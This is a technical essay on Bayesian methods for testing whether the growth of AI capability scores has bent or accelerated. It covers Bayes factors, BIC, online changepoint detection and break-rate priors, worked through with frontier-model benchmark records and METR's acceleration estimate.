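The first factor penalizes vagueness. A prior that allows changes of many sizes can't give much probability to any one of them, and the penalty grows as $w$ becomes large compared with $s$. The exponential rewards fitting the scores better than a straight line does. For an analyst who had predicted a change of exactly 4.5 in advance, this reward would be $e^{z^2/2}$. The fraction $w^2/(w^2+s^2)$ reduces it here because this prior's predictions, like the prior itself, are centred on zero.

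A prior scale of $w = 5$ points a year means that, if the trend bent, the change had about a two-thirds chance of being between −5 and +5. With that scale, the penalty is 0.41 and the reward is 5.27, so the Bayes factor is 2.15 in favour of a bend. No other value of $w$ would raise it above 2.3.

The *Savage-Dickey ratio* reaches the same number by another route, using only the statistical model with the bend. It divides the prior density at a change of zero by the posterior density there:

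$$B=\frac{p(d=0\mid\text{bend})}{p(d=0\mid\text{bend},y)}$$

The prior density at zero is 0.0798. After the scores, the posterior is a normal curve with mean 3.7 and standard deviation 2.0, and its density at zero is 0.0371. Dividing the prior density by the posterior density again gives 2.15. Zero is about half as plausible after the scores as before, so the scores favour a bend by about two to one.

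The ratio also shows why the direction and bend probabilities can differ. The direction probability depends on how much of the posterior lies above zero, while the Bayes factor depends on how far the density *at* zero has fallen from prior to posterior. The prior density at zero was already low because the prior covers a wide range of changes, so a posterior can lie almost entirely above zero when its density at zero has fallen only by half.

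The next table combines the Bayes factor of 2.15 with three priors. The probability that the current rate exceeds 15 points a year is 86% if the trend has a bend and 10% if it is a straight line. The last column averages those two figures, weighted by the probability of a bend.

| Bend probability before the scores | Bend probability after | Direction probability | Rate above 12 points a year | Rate above 15 points a year |
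|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 97% | over 99% | 17% |
| 20% | 35% | 97% | over 99% | 36% |
| 50% | 68% | 97% | over 99% | 62% |

An analyst who started at 20% ends with a direction probability of 97% and a bend probability of 35%. A headline could correctly report either number.

### BIC as a shortcut

Analysts often skip the prior and use the Bayesian information criterion (BIC). Epoch AI used it in its April comparison, where it decided whether the piecewise curve got a break or stayed straight. For one extra parameter and $n$ scores, the difference in BIC converts into an approximate Bayes factor:

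$$B\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\left(\frac{\text{squared error of the line}}{\text{squared error of the bend}}\right)^{n/2}$$

With 13 scores and squared errors of 14.7 and 10.5, this gives 8.9 divided by 3.6, or about 2.5.

BIC contains an implicit prior. When $w$ is much larger than $s$, the exact Bayes factor is close to $(s/w)\,e^{z^2/2}$. BIC has $1/\sqrt n$ in place of $s/w$, so it behaves roughly like a prior scale of $s\sqrt n$, which here is 8 points a year. That scale is reasonable, and the two answers are close. The remaining difference comes mostly from how BIC estimates the scatter.

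The same shortcut, applied to all 18 records, gives odds of about 400,000 to 1 for the bend in April 2024. The exact formula gives odds of only a few thousand to 1 at a prior scale of 5, with GPT-4's error widened to match its published interval. Without GPT-4, it gives odds of 0.95 to 1.

BIC is a poor guide whenever the scores barely constrain the slope change, as in this last case. It gives 0.25, which looks like moderate evidence against a bend, because its implicit prior is spread over implausibly large slope changes. With a standard error of about 15, the scale of that prior is 15 times the square root of 17, or 62 points a year.

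At the other extreme, the exact formula gives odds of about 70 billion to 1 on all 18 records, with every score equally precise. The figure is that large because the formula treats the scatter as known and assumes it follows a normal curve even far into the tail. Neither 400,000 nor 70 billion should be read as real odds, because both depend on the shape of a tail that 18 scores are too few to determine.

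### When nobody fixed the date in advance

So far the date of the bend has been given. Usually nobody knows it, and the prior has to cover many dates. If $\pi_c$ is the prior probability of date $c$, given a bend, and $B_c$ the Bayes factor for a bend at that date, the overall Bayes factor is the average

$$B=\sum_c \pi_c\,B_c$$

The table below gives $B_c$ for a bend at each of the 11 records between o1-mini and Claude Fable 5, with a prior scale of 5.

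| Bend at the release of | Slope change (points a year) | Standard error | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 (Dec 2024) | −3.9 | 5.6 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Mar 2025) | 0.7 | 3.0 | 0.52 |
| o3 (Apr 2025) | 0.7 | 2.8 | 0.51 |
| o3-pro (Jun 2025) | 2.0 | 2.5 | 0.57 |
| GPT-5 (Aug 2025) | 3.0 | 2.4 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5 Pro (Oct 2025) | 4.5 | 2.2 | 2.15 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Nov 2025) | 4.8 | 2.4 | 2.18 |
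| GPT-5.2 Pro (Dec 2025) | 5.0 | 2.7 | 1.84 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex (Feb 2026) | 6.6 | 3.7 | 1.65 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro (Mar 2026) | 6.8 | 4.9 | 1.15 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro (Apr 2026) | 5.4 | 10.7 | 0.93 |

The average Bayes factor for a bend is 1.20 if all 11 dates are equally likely beforehand, and about 1.15 if the prior is spread evenly over the calendar. Either way, the scores provide almost no evidence about whether the frontier bent at some point in this period. A Bayes factor of 1.20 raises the probability of a bend from 20% to 23%.

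The direction probability also falls. It is above 96% for a bend in October or November 2025 but under 60% for one in spring 2025. Weighting each date by how well it explains the scores gives 83%.

An analyst who saw the line on the chart steepen in autumn 2025 and then tested only that date would report a Bayes factor of about 2.2. This overstates the evidence for a bend, because the analyst chose the date using the same scores that test it. A random series nearly always appears to bend at some date, and the largest of 11 Bayes factors will usually exceed their average even if the trend never changed. With equal prior weights, that average is at least one-eleventh of the largest, so choosing the date this way overstates the Bayes factor by at most a factor of 11. Here the overstatement is a factor of 1.8, because neighbouring dates share most of their evidence.

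It therefore matters how 7 October was chosen. It is almost exactly the date one would pick after looking at the data, since the squared error is smallest for a bend a few weeks later, between GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. Someone with a reason from outside the data for choosing October 2025, such as a change in how developers trained their AI models, can use 2.15, but otherwise something nearer 1.2 is more appropriate.

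The regression ignores shared measurement error, which could matter even more than the date. Suppose the index overstated all their leads over GPT-5 by the same proportion, enough that Claude Fable 5's true score was at the bottom of its interval. Refitting the scores on that assumption gives a slope change of −0.1 instead of 4.5. If the leads are instead scaled up so that Claude Fable 5 is at the top of its interval, the slope change is 9.3.

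### Later scores

At the start of September 2026, the straight line reaches 165.2 and the bent line 166.8. Epoch AI's new top scores that month were 165 and 167. On its own, the 165 favours the straight line by about 2.4 to 1, and the 167 favours the bent line by about 2.2 to 1, so together they don't clearly favour either line.

Those scores also come from a later edition of the index than the table used for the two lines. The lines are only 1.6 points apart, and refitting the index can move existing scores by that much.

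The next frontier reading, from the data-visualisation site Globaia, is 174 in November 2026, after the release of Claude Fable 5.2. The straight line reaches about 168 by then and the bent line about 170, so the new score is well above both. But the same edition puts GPT-4 at 122, compared with 126 in the September table, so a proper test would refit both lines to a complete November table. Even within one edition, a single high score isn't enough to tell a one-off jump from the start of a steeper climb, a question Globaia leaves open.

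### What "linear" growth rules out

Epoch AI wrote that, since the first reasoning AI models, the frontier "has advanced linearly by 14 points per year". The 13 records support this claim about the rate, since a straight line accounts for 97.9% of the variance in their scores.

The word "linearly" is compatible with a second speed-up. The bent line accounts for 98.5% of the variance, and a slope that goes from 12.5 to 17.0 points a year over 21 months looks nearly straight on a chart. The straight and bent lines describe the past similarly but imply different current rates. The straight line gives 14.2 points a year, with a standard error of 0.6, and the bent line gives 17.0, with a standard error of 1.5.

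A third possibility is a one-off jump. A trend line with a constant slope of 13.4 points a year and a jump of 1.9 points at GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026 has a squared error of 10.8, compared with 10.5 for the bend. The two fit about equally well, although the jump, like the October bend, is dated to fit the scores. A forecaster who preferred the jump would predict a gain over the coming year 3.6 points smaller than one who preferred the bend.

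Discussions of Claude Mythos, an Anthropic AI model that scored far above its predecessors in spring 2026, often confuse jumps with bends. The title of one analysis, *Over eight months of progress in two*, describes a gain of six months on the old trend. The analysis then considers what would follow if time horizons had accelerated in proportion, and calculates a doubling every one to two months, compared with three to four before. That calculation assumes a bend. If AI models continued to make eight months of progress every two months, they would be 42 months ahead of the old trend a year later, whereas after a jump they would still be six months ahead.

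### Level and rate in Naam's argument

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam argues that benchmark trends badly overstate what AI systems can do in real work. He draws on data from OpenAI and Google about how their staff use AI. Only one of the essay's two claims concerns the speed of progress.

One claim is about the trend's level. Naam says that METR's time horizons, and forecasts that extend them, greatly overestimate the length of real research tasks an AI model can complete. If the real horizon were always a tenth of the benchmark figure, the real trend would lie 3.3 doublings below the benchmark trend on a log scale. This constant gap would not affect the slope or any change in it, so all three probabilities of acceleration would stay the same.

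The other claim is about the rate of growth. Naam reports that OpenAI's internal task horizon, measured at an 80% success rate, grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than predicted by either an extrapolation of METR's chart or *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress. This bears on the rate probability because it compares current growth with a stated value. It doesn't show that growth has slowed, or even that it hasn't sped up, because a growth rate can double and still fall short of an ambitious forecast.

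Four months is also a short time for measuring a growth rate. If each of two horizon readings four months apart has an error of a quarter of a doubling, the error in the growth rate is about one doubling a year. That is a large error when the long-run pace is only about two doublings a year, but it matters less for testing forecasts of five or six.

Naam's point that benchmarks favour tasks a computer can mark is harder to dismiss. If AI models are improving faster on those tasks than on messy ones, the gap will widen, and any acceleration in the benchmark trend will overstate the acceleration in real usefulness.

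### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR made the strongest claim of a recent speed-up on 5 November 2026 in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, after its researchers had spent 11 weeks with the company's internal data. The blog thezvi quotes the main findings at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR used AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI, and estimated that the scores of Anthropic's AI models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to Globaia, growth rose from about 15 points a year to about 29.

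The interval lies entirely above 1, so the direction probability is practically 100%. A rough bend probability requires a Bayes factor. On a log scale, the ratio of 1.9 is 0.64, and the width of the interval implies a standard error of 0.16, so the estimate is four standard errors above zero. If the prior scale on that log ratio is 0.5, meaning that a typical change multiplies or divides the growth rate by about 1.6, the formula gives a Bayes factor of about 500. This is strong evidence of a change, compared with the Bayes factor of 2.15 from the public frontier, if METR's interval covers all the relevant uncertainty and the October date was chosen independently of the data.

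Part of the difference comes from following one company. Anthropic was behind the frontier in autumn 2025 and level with it by the following June. In Epoch AI's September table, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released at the end of September 2025, scored 146.9, three points below GPT-5. Claude Fable 5 set the overall record at 162.5. Anthropic's best public score therefore rose by 15.6 points in just over eight months, and 3.1 of those points were catching up to GPT-5. Anthropic's growth rate rose from 12.9 points a year between Claude 3 Opus and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 22.4 points a year between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Fable 5, a ratio of 1.7.

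METR checked this by adding other developers' AI models to the trend, and the ratio fell from 1.9 to 1.4. According to Globaia, METR thinks the lower figure is more accurate if Anthropic trailed the frontier in 2025 and has since caught up, but too low if other developers tuned their earlier AI models more closely to these benchmarks. That tuning would have inflated the old scores and flattened the later rise.

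The bend probability depends heavily on which of these readings is used. If the ratio of 1.4 had the same standard error on the log scale, the Bayes factor would be 2.3 instead of 500. The bent line through the 13 public records has a ratio of 1.36 and a Bayes factor of 2.15, so the pooled result and the public frontier agree closely.

The case for a bend over a jump depends mainly on unreleased AI models. thezvi concedes that someone looking only at released models could see a step change at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate, but argues that the internal scores rule this out. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, three unreleased models finished training between July and October 2026. Including them is the main reason METR's ratio is 1.9, compared with the 1.7 Anthropic gave in the documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model. Three strong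 results in a row are better evidence of a higher slope than one would be, but they are also the last three points in the series, where each has the most influence on the estimated later slope.

The ratio also depends on the earlier rate. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warning that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. A slow baseline would raise the ratio without affecting the current rate, so METR's estimate of about 29 points a year could be right even if "twice as fast as before" is misleading about how unusual the present rate is. METR also warned that AECI measures tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may overstate the real improvement.

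Alongside the AECI result, METR judged more broadly that Anthropic was improving its AI models on well-specified tasks at "around twice" the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, and said that 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't surprise it. This range is wider than the statistical interval because it also reflects staff interviews, surveys and internal records. METR's researchers disagreed on some points, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. In the public version, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Outsiders can recompute a Bayes factor from the AECI interval, but they have to decide how far to trust METR's broader judgement.

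Three months earlier, Globaia reports, even the most bullish member of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, had given less than a 4% chance to a pace this fast. Raising a prior of 4% to even odds requires a Bayes factor of 24. The Anthropic-only series would provide a factor many times larger, while the pooled series would raise the probability only to about 9%. After METR's report, all six of the group's forecasters expected an AI system to match the best human AI researchers during 2027.

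Their forecast requires the pace of progress to keep rising after the first increase. If the pace doubled once and now stays constant, 2027 will see about two years of progress at the earlier rate. If each improvement in AI speeds up the research behind the next one, the pace will keep rising, and the group calculates four to five years of progress in 2027. As the newsletter *Scheme* pointed out, METR's results so far fit both scenarios.

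## Updating the probability of a change as each result arrives

The fits so far use a finished series. But new AI models come out every few weeks, and after each one people ask whether the trend has just changed. Online changepoint detection keeps a set of probabilities about whether it has and updates them with every new result. The best-known version comes from Adams and MacKay (2007), *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*. Fearnhead and Liu published a closely related method the same year in *On-line Inference for Multiple Change Points Problems*.

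Both versions allow any number of changepoints, which divide the series into regimes. The parameters stay constant within a regime and are redrawn from the same prior at each changepoint. The growth rate before a changepoint therefore carries no information about the growth rate after it.

This assumption greatly reduces the computation. There are 131,072 ways to split 18 observations into regimes, but predicting the next observation requires only the date when the current regime began, which has 18 possibilities. The algorithm assigns a probability to each possible run length, which is the number of observations in the current regime.

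### One step of the algorithm

Let $h$ be the break rate per step, $x_t$ the new observation, and $q_{t-1}(r)$ the probability of run length $r$ before it arrived. The first step is to compute $\pi_t(r)$, the probability density of $x_t$ given only the last $r$ observations. A new regime has no observations yet, so its density $\pi_t(0)$ comes from the prior alone.

Either the current regime continues, which makes the run one longer, or a new one begins with $x_t$, which resets the run length to 1. These possibilities have the weights

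$$\tilde q_t(r+1)=(1-h)\,\pi_t(r)\,q_{t-1}(r)\qquad\text{(growth)}$$

$$\tilde q_t(1)=h\,\pi_t(0)\qquad\text{(reset)}$$

Dividing each weight by the sum of the weights gives probabilities that add up to 1. This sum is also the density of the new observation given all the earlier ones, so multiplying the sums from every step gives the marginal likelihood of the whole series.

The last step is to update a short summary of the data in each run. If the observations in a regime scatter normally around an unknown mean, with a known standard deviation $\tau$, the summary is just their number $r$ and their sum $S_r$. With a normal prior on the mean, centred on $m_0$ with standard deviation $s_0$, the formulas in Gundersen's *Implementing Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* give

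$$v_r=\left(\frac{1}{s_0^2}+\frac{r}{\tau^2}\right)^{-1},\qquad m_r=v_r\left(\frac{m_0}{s_0^2}+\frac{S_r}{\tau^2}\right)$$

The prediction for the next observation is a normal distribution with mean $m_r$ and variance $v_r+\tau^2$. A short run has a large $v_r$, so its predictions are imprecise, but they become more precise as the run grows.

For the reset, the equations above follow Fearnhead and Liu, who score the new observation under the new regime's prior straight away. Adams and MacKay instead score it under the existing runs and then allow for a changepoint after it. With a constant break rate of 10%, run length zero in their version has a probability of exactly 10% after every observation, however surprising, and the evidence for a change appears at run length one. Both conventions carry the same information, but an alert based on run length zero would never go off in theirs.

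The number of possible run lengths grows by one at each step, so the work per step grows in proportion to the length of the series and the total work grows with its square. Adams and MacKay suggest dropping run lengths in the tail whose combined probability is below about one in ten thousand, which keeps the average work per step roughly constant. Dropping them hardly matters for 18 records, since the full calculation needs only 171 weights.

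Adams and MacKay tested the algorithm on three series: 4,050 rock measurements from the drilling of a well, three years of daily returns on the Dow Jones index, and the dates of British coal-mining disasters from 1851 to 1962. They set the expected gap between changepoints in the well data at 250 measurements, which implies about 16 regimes in the series. A frontier series is much shorter, and at a break rate of 10% per half-year, the expected gap is five years, longer than the whole record since GPT-4.

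### Six half-year gains

An example small enough to work by hand uses the gain in the frontier score over each half-year from July 2023 to July 2026. In Epoch AI's September table, these gains are 0.00, 3.81, 12.67, 4.84, 7.56 and 7.41 points. In this example, the noise has a standard deviation of 3 points, and each regime's mean gain has a normal prior with mean 7 points and standard deviation 5 points. The break rate is 0.1 per half-year, and the first regime begins with the first gain.

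The update is clearest at the third gain, which was 12.67 points. Before it arrived, the probability of no change since the start was 93%, and the probability that a new regime had begun with the second gain was 7%. The table shows how the third gain changed these probabilities.

| Current regime began with | Predicted gain | Density at 12.67 | Probability before the gain | Product | Probability after |
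|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First gain | 2.7 ± 3.6 | 0.0023 | 0.839 | 0.0019 | 27% |
| Second gain | 4.7 ± 4.0 | 0.0129 | 0.061 | 0.0008 | 11% |
| Third gain | 7.0 ± 5.8 | 0.0426 | 0.100 | 0.0043 | 61% |

The fourth column already includes the break rate, so the 93% becomes 0.93 × 0.9, or 0.839. A gain of 12.67 is 2.8 standard deviations above the prediction for an unchanged regime. The gain is also unlikely under a new regime, but the prior for a new regime covers a wide range of growth rates, so it gives this gain a density almost 19 times as high. This ratio outweighs the low prior probability of a change.

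An analyst doing this in January 2025 would have reported a 61% chance that a new regime had just begun. The next three gains made that look less likely:

| Half-year | Gain | Predicted if nothing had changed | No change since the start | Latest change in second half of 2024 | New regime just begun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, second half | 0.00 | | 100% | | |
| 2024, first half | 3.81 | 1.9 ± 4.0 | 93% | | 7% |
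| 2024, second half | 12.67 | 2.7 ± 3.6 | 27% | 61% | 61% |
| 2025, first half | 4.84 | 5.7 ± 3.4 | 49% | 27% | 11% |
| 2025, second half | 7.56 | 5.5 ± 3.3 | 44% | 26% | 7% |
| 2026, first half | 7.41 | 5.9 ± 3.3 | 40% | 25% | 6% |

By July 2026, the most likely single account is that the growth rate never changed, with a probability of 40%. There is a 25% probability that the latest change came in the second half of 2024, and the rest is spread over earlier and later dates. The 25% excludes histories in which the trend changed in late 2024 and then changed again. Fearnhead and Liu recover such histories by working backwards. They pick a date for the latest changepoint, then use the probabilities stored at that date to pick the one before it. An exact sum over all possible histories gives a 34% probability that the trend changed at the third gain, whether or not it changed again later.

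Adams and MacKay designed the algorithm mainly for prediction, and its forecast depends less on the run length than these percentages suggest. The mean gain is 6.1 points per half-year if nothing changed, and 8.0 if the latest change came in late 2024. The average over all run lengths, weighted by their probabilities, is 6.9, or 13.9 points a year. At that rate, the frontier would reach 169.4 on 1 January 2027, with a 90% interval from about 163 to 175. Epoch AI's straight line through the reasoning AI models reaches 169.9 on the same day, with an interval from 166 to 176.

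### Why the alarm faded

A large gain has three possible explanations, which we can't distinguish until later results arrive. If the trend became steeper, later gains should stay high. If the frontier jumped once, later gains should return to their old size. If measurement error made the latest score too high, the next gain should be unusually small, because it is measured from that inflated score.

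The gain of 4.84 points in early 2025 fit poorly with a new regime growing at over 11 points per half-year, the rate estimated from the third gain alone. Its probability density was four times as high under an unchanged regime, whose estimated mean had by then risen to 5.7. If the frontier had instead gained another 12.67 points, the probability of a change in late 2024 would have risen from 61% to 80%, and the probability of no change would have fallen to 5%.

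"No change" here means no change in the growth rate, but it allows for jumps in the score. The score is the sum of the gains, so an unusually large gain raises the frontier permanently unless an unusually small one later offsets it. "Noise" in this calculation therefore includes jumps as well as measurement error, and the 40% includes the possibility that reasoning AI models gave the frontier a one-off lift.

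A jump together with a bend, which fitted the 18 records best earlier, is harder to represent because it needs two changepoints, one when the large gain begins and another when it ends. With a break rate of 0.1, the prior probability of that pair is only 1%. It rises to 6% after all six gains.

Fearnhead and Liu noticed in their tests that the evidence for a changepoint at a given date can shift substantially as more data arrive. They warn that an approximation that discards unlikely run lengths can't recover one that later observations strongly support. Saatçi, Turner and Rasmussen (2010), in *Gaussian Process Change Point Models*, treat the ability to revise run-length probabilities as an advantage over CUSUM, an older method that raises an alert when a running total of deviations crosses a threshold and can't correct the alert if it was mistaken.

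They also used a stricter threshold in a test on honeybee dances, where observers had labelled the true changes. They raised an alert only when the probability of a change since the last alert exceeded 95%. In the half-year series, the probability of any change peaked at 73%, after the third gain, so that rule would have raised no alert.

A short run length indicates that the parameters changed recently, but not whether growth rose or slowed. To find the direction, an analyst has to compare the estimated means before and after the changepoint. If separate regimes began with the third and fourth gains, the latest change was probably a slowdown, from about 11 points per half-year to about 7. If there was a single change, at the third gain, the estimated mean went from 2.7 to 8.0 points per half-year, and the probability of a rise is 99%. This direction probability assumes that the change happened,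 which itself has only modest support.

### What the gains contribute

The assumed break rate and the assumed noise affect the result in different ways. The Bayes factor in the last column of this table compares the hypothesis of at least one change with that of no change.

| Break rate per half-year | Noise (points) | New regime just begun, after third gain | No change, before any data | No change, after sixth gain | Bayes factor for a change |
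|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 3 | 26% | 90% | 82% | 2.1 |
| 0.1 | 3 | 61% | 59% | 40% | 2.1 |
| 0.25 | 3 | 77% | 24% | 12% | 2.3 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 98% | 59% | 3% | 55 |
| 0.1 | 4 | 28% | 59% | 57% | 1.1 |

Changing the break rate moves the final probability of no change from 82% to 12%. With noise of 3 points, the six gains roughly double the odds of a change whichever break rate the analyst starts from, so almost all of the difference between the first three rows was present before the first gain.

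If the noise has a standard deviation of 2 points instead of 3, the Bayes factor rises from 2.1 to 55, and the analyst would be almost certain that growth had changed at least once. But the same calculation gives a 39% probability that new regimes began at both the third and fourth gains, which would mean a rapid half-year followed by a return to slower growth.

The right noise level is hard to determine. Any value between 2 and 3 points is defensible, and the conclusion changes most within that range. If the errors in two scores are independent and each has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between the scores has a standard deviation of 2.1 points. Uneven release timing adds more noise. For example, a developer that brings a launch forward from January to December moves several points into the earlier half-year.

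Fearnhead and Liu's algorithm requires such quantities to be known in advance, which Caron, Doucet and Gottardo call a severe limitation in *On-line changepoint detection and parameter estimation with application to genomic data*. They estimate the quantities as the data arrive. Saatçi and colleagues found the Adams–MacKay algorithm highly sensitive to these quantities, and tuned them to maximize the marginal likelihood of past data. But they had long training series, such as 200 years of water levels on the Nile. With six gains, only one of them surprising, we can't reliably tell noise from change.

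The probabilities also depend on where the half-years start. Starting the windows in April and October instead of January and July gives gains of 0.00, 0.32, 10.13, 7.99, 5.37 and 8.55 points between April 2023 and April 2026. With the original break rate and noise, the final probability of no change falls from 40% to 22%, and the probability that the latest change came between April and October 2024 is 53%. The underlying scores are the same except at the ends. The probabilities change because o1-mini and o1, which came out three months apart, now fall in separate windows, so a single very large gain becomes two large ones in a row, which looks much more like a bend in the trend.

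### Connected trends and irregular dates

Using the records directly, with their actual release dates, avoids arbitrary windows but requires a trend line in each regime instead of a constant mean. Fearnhead and Liu's 2007 algorithm can fit a separate regression in each regime, but the lines are unconnected, so a changepoint discards all information about the frontier's level as well as its slope. The first record of the new regime therefore provides almost no information about the new growth rate, because a line of any slope can pass through a single point.

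*Adaptive, Robust and Scalable Bayesian Filtering for Online Learning* calls this kind of algorithm "runlength with prior reset". For capability trends, the full reset is the part that needs replacing.

The run lengths in that 2025 work still show when the last change happened, but a capability trend should keep the same level at the moment its slope changes.

Fearnhead and Liu (2009), in *Efficient Bayesian Analysis of Multiple Changepoint Models with Dependence across Segments*, solve this by letting each regime depend on the one before it. Their model has two types of changepoint, which are equally likely beforehand. At a continuous changepoint, the new curve starts where the old one ended, so the trend can bend but not jump. At a discontinuous changepoint, the new curve can start anywhere, so the trend can jump and change slope at once. The algorithm estimates the probability of each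 type along with the dates of the changepoints.

The connection between regimes makes exact calculation impractical. The starting level of a new regime depends on where the previous one ended, which depends on when that one began, and so on back to the start, so the number of possible histories grows exponentially. Fearnhead and Liu replace the resulting mixture of distributions for the starting level with a single normal distribution that has the same mean and variance. The error from this approximation was negligible in their simulations.

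Making regimes depend on each other can also reduce false alarms. *Efficient Bayesian Inference for Switching State-Space Models using Discrete Particle Markov Chain* (2010) credits this dependence with avoiding spurious changepoints in the well-drilling data. In Fearnhead and Liu's version, however, only the level carries over, and the new slope comes from a prior centred on zero, whatever the old slope was. The expected slope of a frontier that had been climbing at 14 points a year would therefore fall to zero after every continuous changepoint, so centring the new slope on the old one makes more sense for capability data.

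The half-year example has a milder form of the same problem. Its prior for every new regime is centred on 7 points, so after two slow gains it gives an 81% probability that any change will be a speed-up. Seven points per half-year is also the pace that Epoch AI measured from these same scores, so the prior already uses some of the data.

Release dates require a further adjustment. Fearnhead and Liu's trend lines use the actual dates, but their break rate applies per observation, as it does in Adams and MacKay's version. A changepoint would then be as likely in the 16 days between Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 as in the 352 days between GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. If changes occur at a constant rate $\lambda$ per year, the probability of at least one in a gap of $\Delta$ years is

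$$h(\Delta)=1-e^{-\lambda\Delta}$$

A break rate of 0.1 per half-year corresponds to $\lambda=0.21$, which gives 0.9% for the short gap and 18% for the long one.

A frontier series also can't fall, but the normal distribution allows negative gains. After the first two gains, the probability of a negative third gain under the unchanged regime was 23%. The gain of 0.00 in late 2023 is a related problem, because it means only that no new release beat GPT-4. The best new release, Claude Instant, scored 121.1, five points short. A better likelihood would use the probability that every new release falls below the record, instead of treating zero as an ordinary measurement.

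The algorithm stores summaries of past data, and each refit of the index makes those summaries out of date. Lowering only GPT-4's score, to its November edition value of 122, would raise the second gain from 3.8 to 8.0 points and reduce the probability of a new regime after the third gain from 61% to 23%. The final probability of no change would rise only from 40% to 45%. With so few records, it is easy to avoid outdated summaries by rerunning the whole calculation on each new edition.

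### Looking again after every release

In ordinary significance testing, checking for a change after every release raises the chance of a false alarm. Testing 20 independent gains at the 5% level gives a 64% chance of at least one false alarm if the trend never changes. The usual remedy is to make each test stricter.

Rouder (2014) argues in *Optional stopping* that Bayesians don't need such a correction. Etz (2016), summarizing the argument in *Sunday Bayes optional stopping is no problem for Bayesians*, writes that posterior odds remain a valid statement of belief however the researcher decided when to stop. Bayes's rule uses the probability of the scores that arrived, which doesn't depend on when the analyst planned to look at them. An analyst who had decided to stop at the first reading above 60% would have stopped in January 2025 with 61%, the same result as an analyst who had always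 planned to look only once, in that month.

If the prior is right, checking often can't raise the probability of a given claim on average, because the expected value of tomorrow's probability is today's probability. A large gain may raise it, but the chance of a disappointing gain balances this exactly. When an analyst with this prior reports a probability of 61%, the claim is true 61% of the time, even if the analyst chose to report only when the probability was 61%.

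R-bloggers' *Optional stopping with Bayes factors* (2021) separates the unchanged posterior from the match between stated and actual frequencies. It associates the first with analysts who truly believe their prior. De Heide and Grünwald (2017), in *Why optional stopping can be a problem for Bayesians*, show that problems arise with default or pragmatic priors, which people choose for convenience. Most practical applications, including the half-year example, use such priors.

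A simplified case shows the size of the problem. Suppose the trend has been stable for so long that the analyst knows its mean gain is 7 points, and the analyst raises an alarm whenever the probability of a new regime exceeds 50%. With a break rate of 0.1 and noise of 3 points, a gain must be more than 8.4 points away from 7 to trigger an alarm. The table shows what would happen over 1,000 such half-years if those assumptions were right, and if one of them were wrong.

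| True break rate | True noise (points) | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3 | 15 | 5 | 76% |
| 0.1 | 4 | 19 | 33 | 37% |
| 0.02 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 37% |

When the assumptions are right, 76% of the alarms are correct, matching the average probability the analyst reports with them. If the noise is 4 points instead of 3, the analyst still reports a probability above 50% with every alarm, but only 37% of the alarms are correct. Overestimating the break rate has the same effect on that share, because real changes are then too rare to outnumber the false alarms.

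The chance of at least one false alarm grows with each check. Over 20 half-years with a stable trend, it is 10% if the noise is 3 points and 52% if it is 4. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms, but the stated probabilities would still be wrong. Correcting them requires better estimates of the noise and the break rate, and a series with one or two possible changes in three years contains very little information about how often changes occur.

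## How often the prior expects trends to break

Most of the information about the break rate has to come from the prior. The simplest prior is a constant break rate, which makes a change equally likely in every period, however long the current trend has lasted. If each period has a probability $h$ of a break, the length of a regime follows a geometric distribution:

$$P(\text{length}=r)=h(1-h)^{r-1}$$

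The average regime length is $1/h$. At 10% per half-year, one of the rates in the online example, regimes last five years on average, but their lengths vary widely. The most probable length is a single half-year, about half of all regimes end within three and a half years, and one in eight lasts more than ten years.

In continuous time, the number of breaks follows a Poisson distribution. The next table shows what the prior implies at three break rates for the 3.24 years from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5.

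| Break rate | No break | One break | Two or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in ten years | 72% | 23% | 4% |
| One in three years | 34% | 37% | 29% |
| One a year | 4% | 13% | 83% |

A prior that averages one break a year nearly rules out constant growth since GPT-4 before any data is considered. Researchers can easily choose such a prior by accident, because a 50% chance of a change in any period of about eight months doesn't sound extreme.

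A constant rate also means that a trend doesn't become more likely to break the longer it lasts. Koop and Potter (2004), in *Forecasting and estimating multiple change-point models*, instead give regime lengths a Poisson distribution, so the lengths vary less. With an average length of ten half-years, the standard deviation falls from about 9.5 half-years to about 3, and the chance that a regime lasts only one half-year falls from 10% to below 0.1%. Choosing between the two priors from data would require several complete regimes, and the frontier series has one or two at most.

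### Neutral priors that are not neutral

Another common approach fixes the number of breaks and treats every date as equally likely. With one break, this works as intended, except that it assumes a break occurred. It also agrees with a constant break rate, under which a break is equally likely to fall on any date if exactly one occurs.

With two breaks, the obvious extension is to pick the first date evenly from all those available, then pick the second evenly from the dates that remain. Koop and Potter (2009), in *Prior Elicitation in Multiple Change-Point Models*, examine the undesirable properties of priors like this one. If the series has $T$ observations and the second break comes straight after observation $j$, its prior probability is

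$$P(\tau_2=j)=\frac{1}{T-2}\sum_{i=2}^{j}\frac{1}{T-i}$$

The prior probability of the second break rises towards the end of the series. A late first break leaves few dates for the second, so each of them gets a large share. For the 18 records, the earliest possible date for the second break gets 0.4% of the probability and the last gets 21%. Almost half, 48%, goes to the last three records, from GPT-5.4 Pro onwards, so an analyst who used this prior thinking it was neutral would have started with roughly even odds that growth had changed since March 2026.

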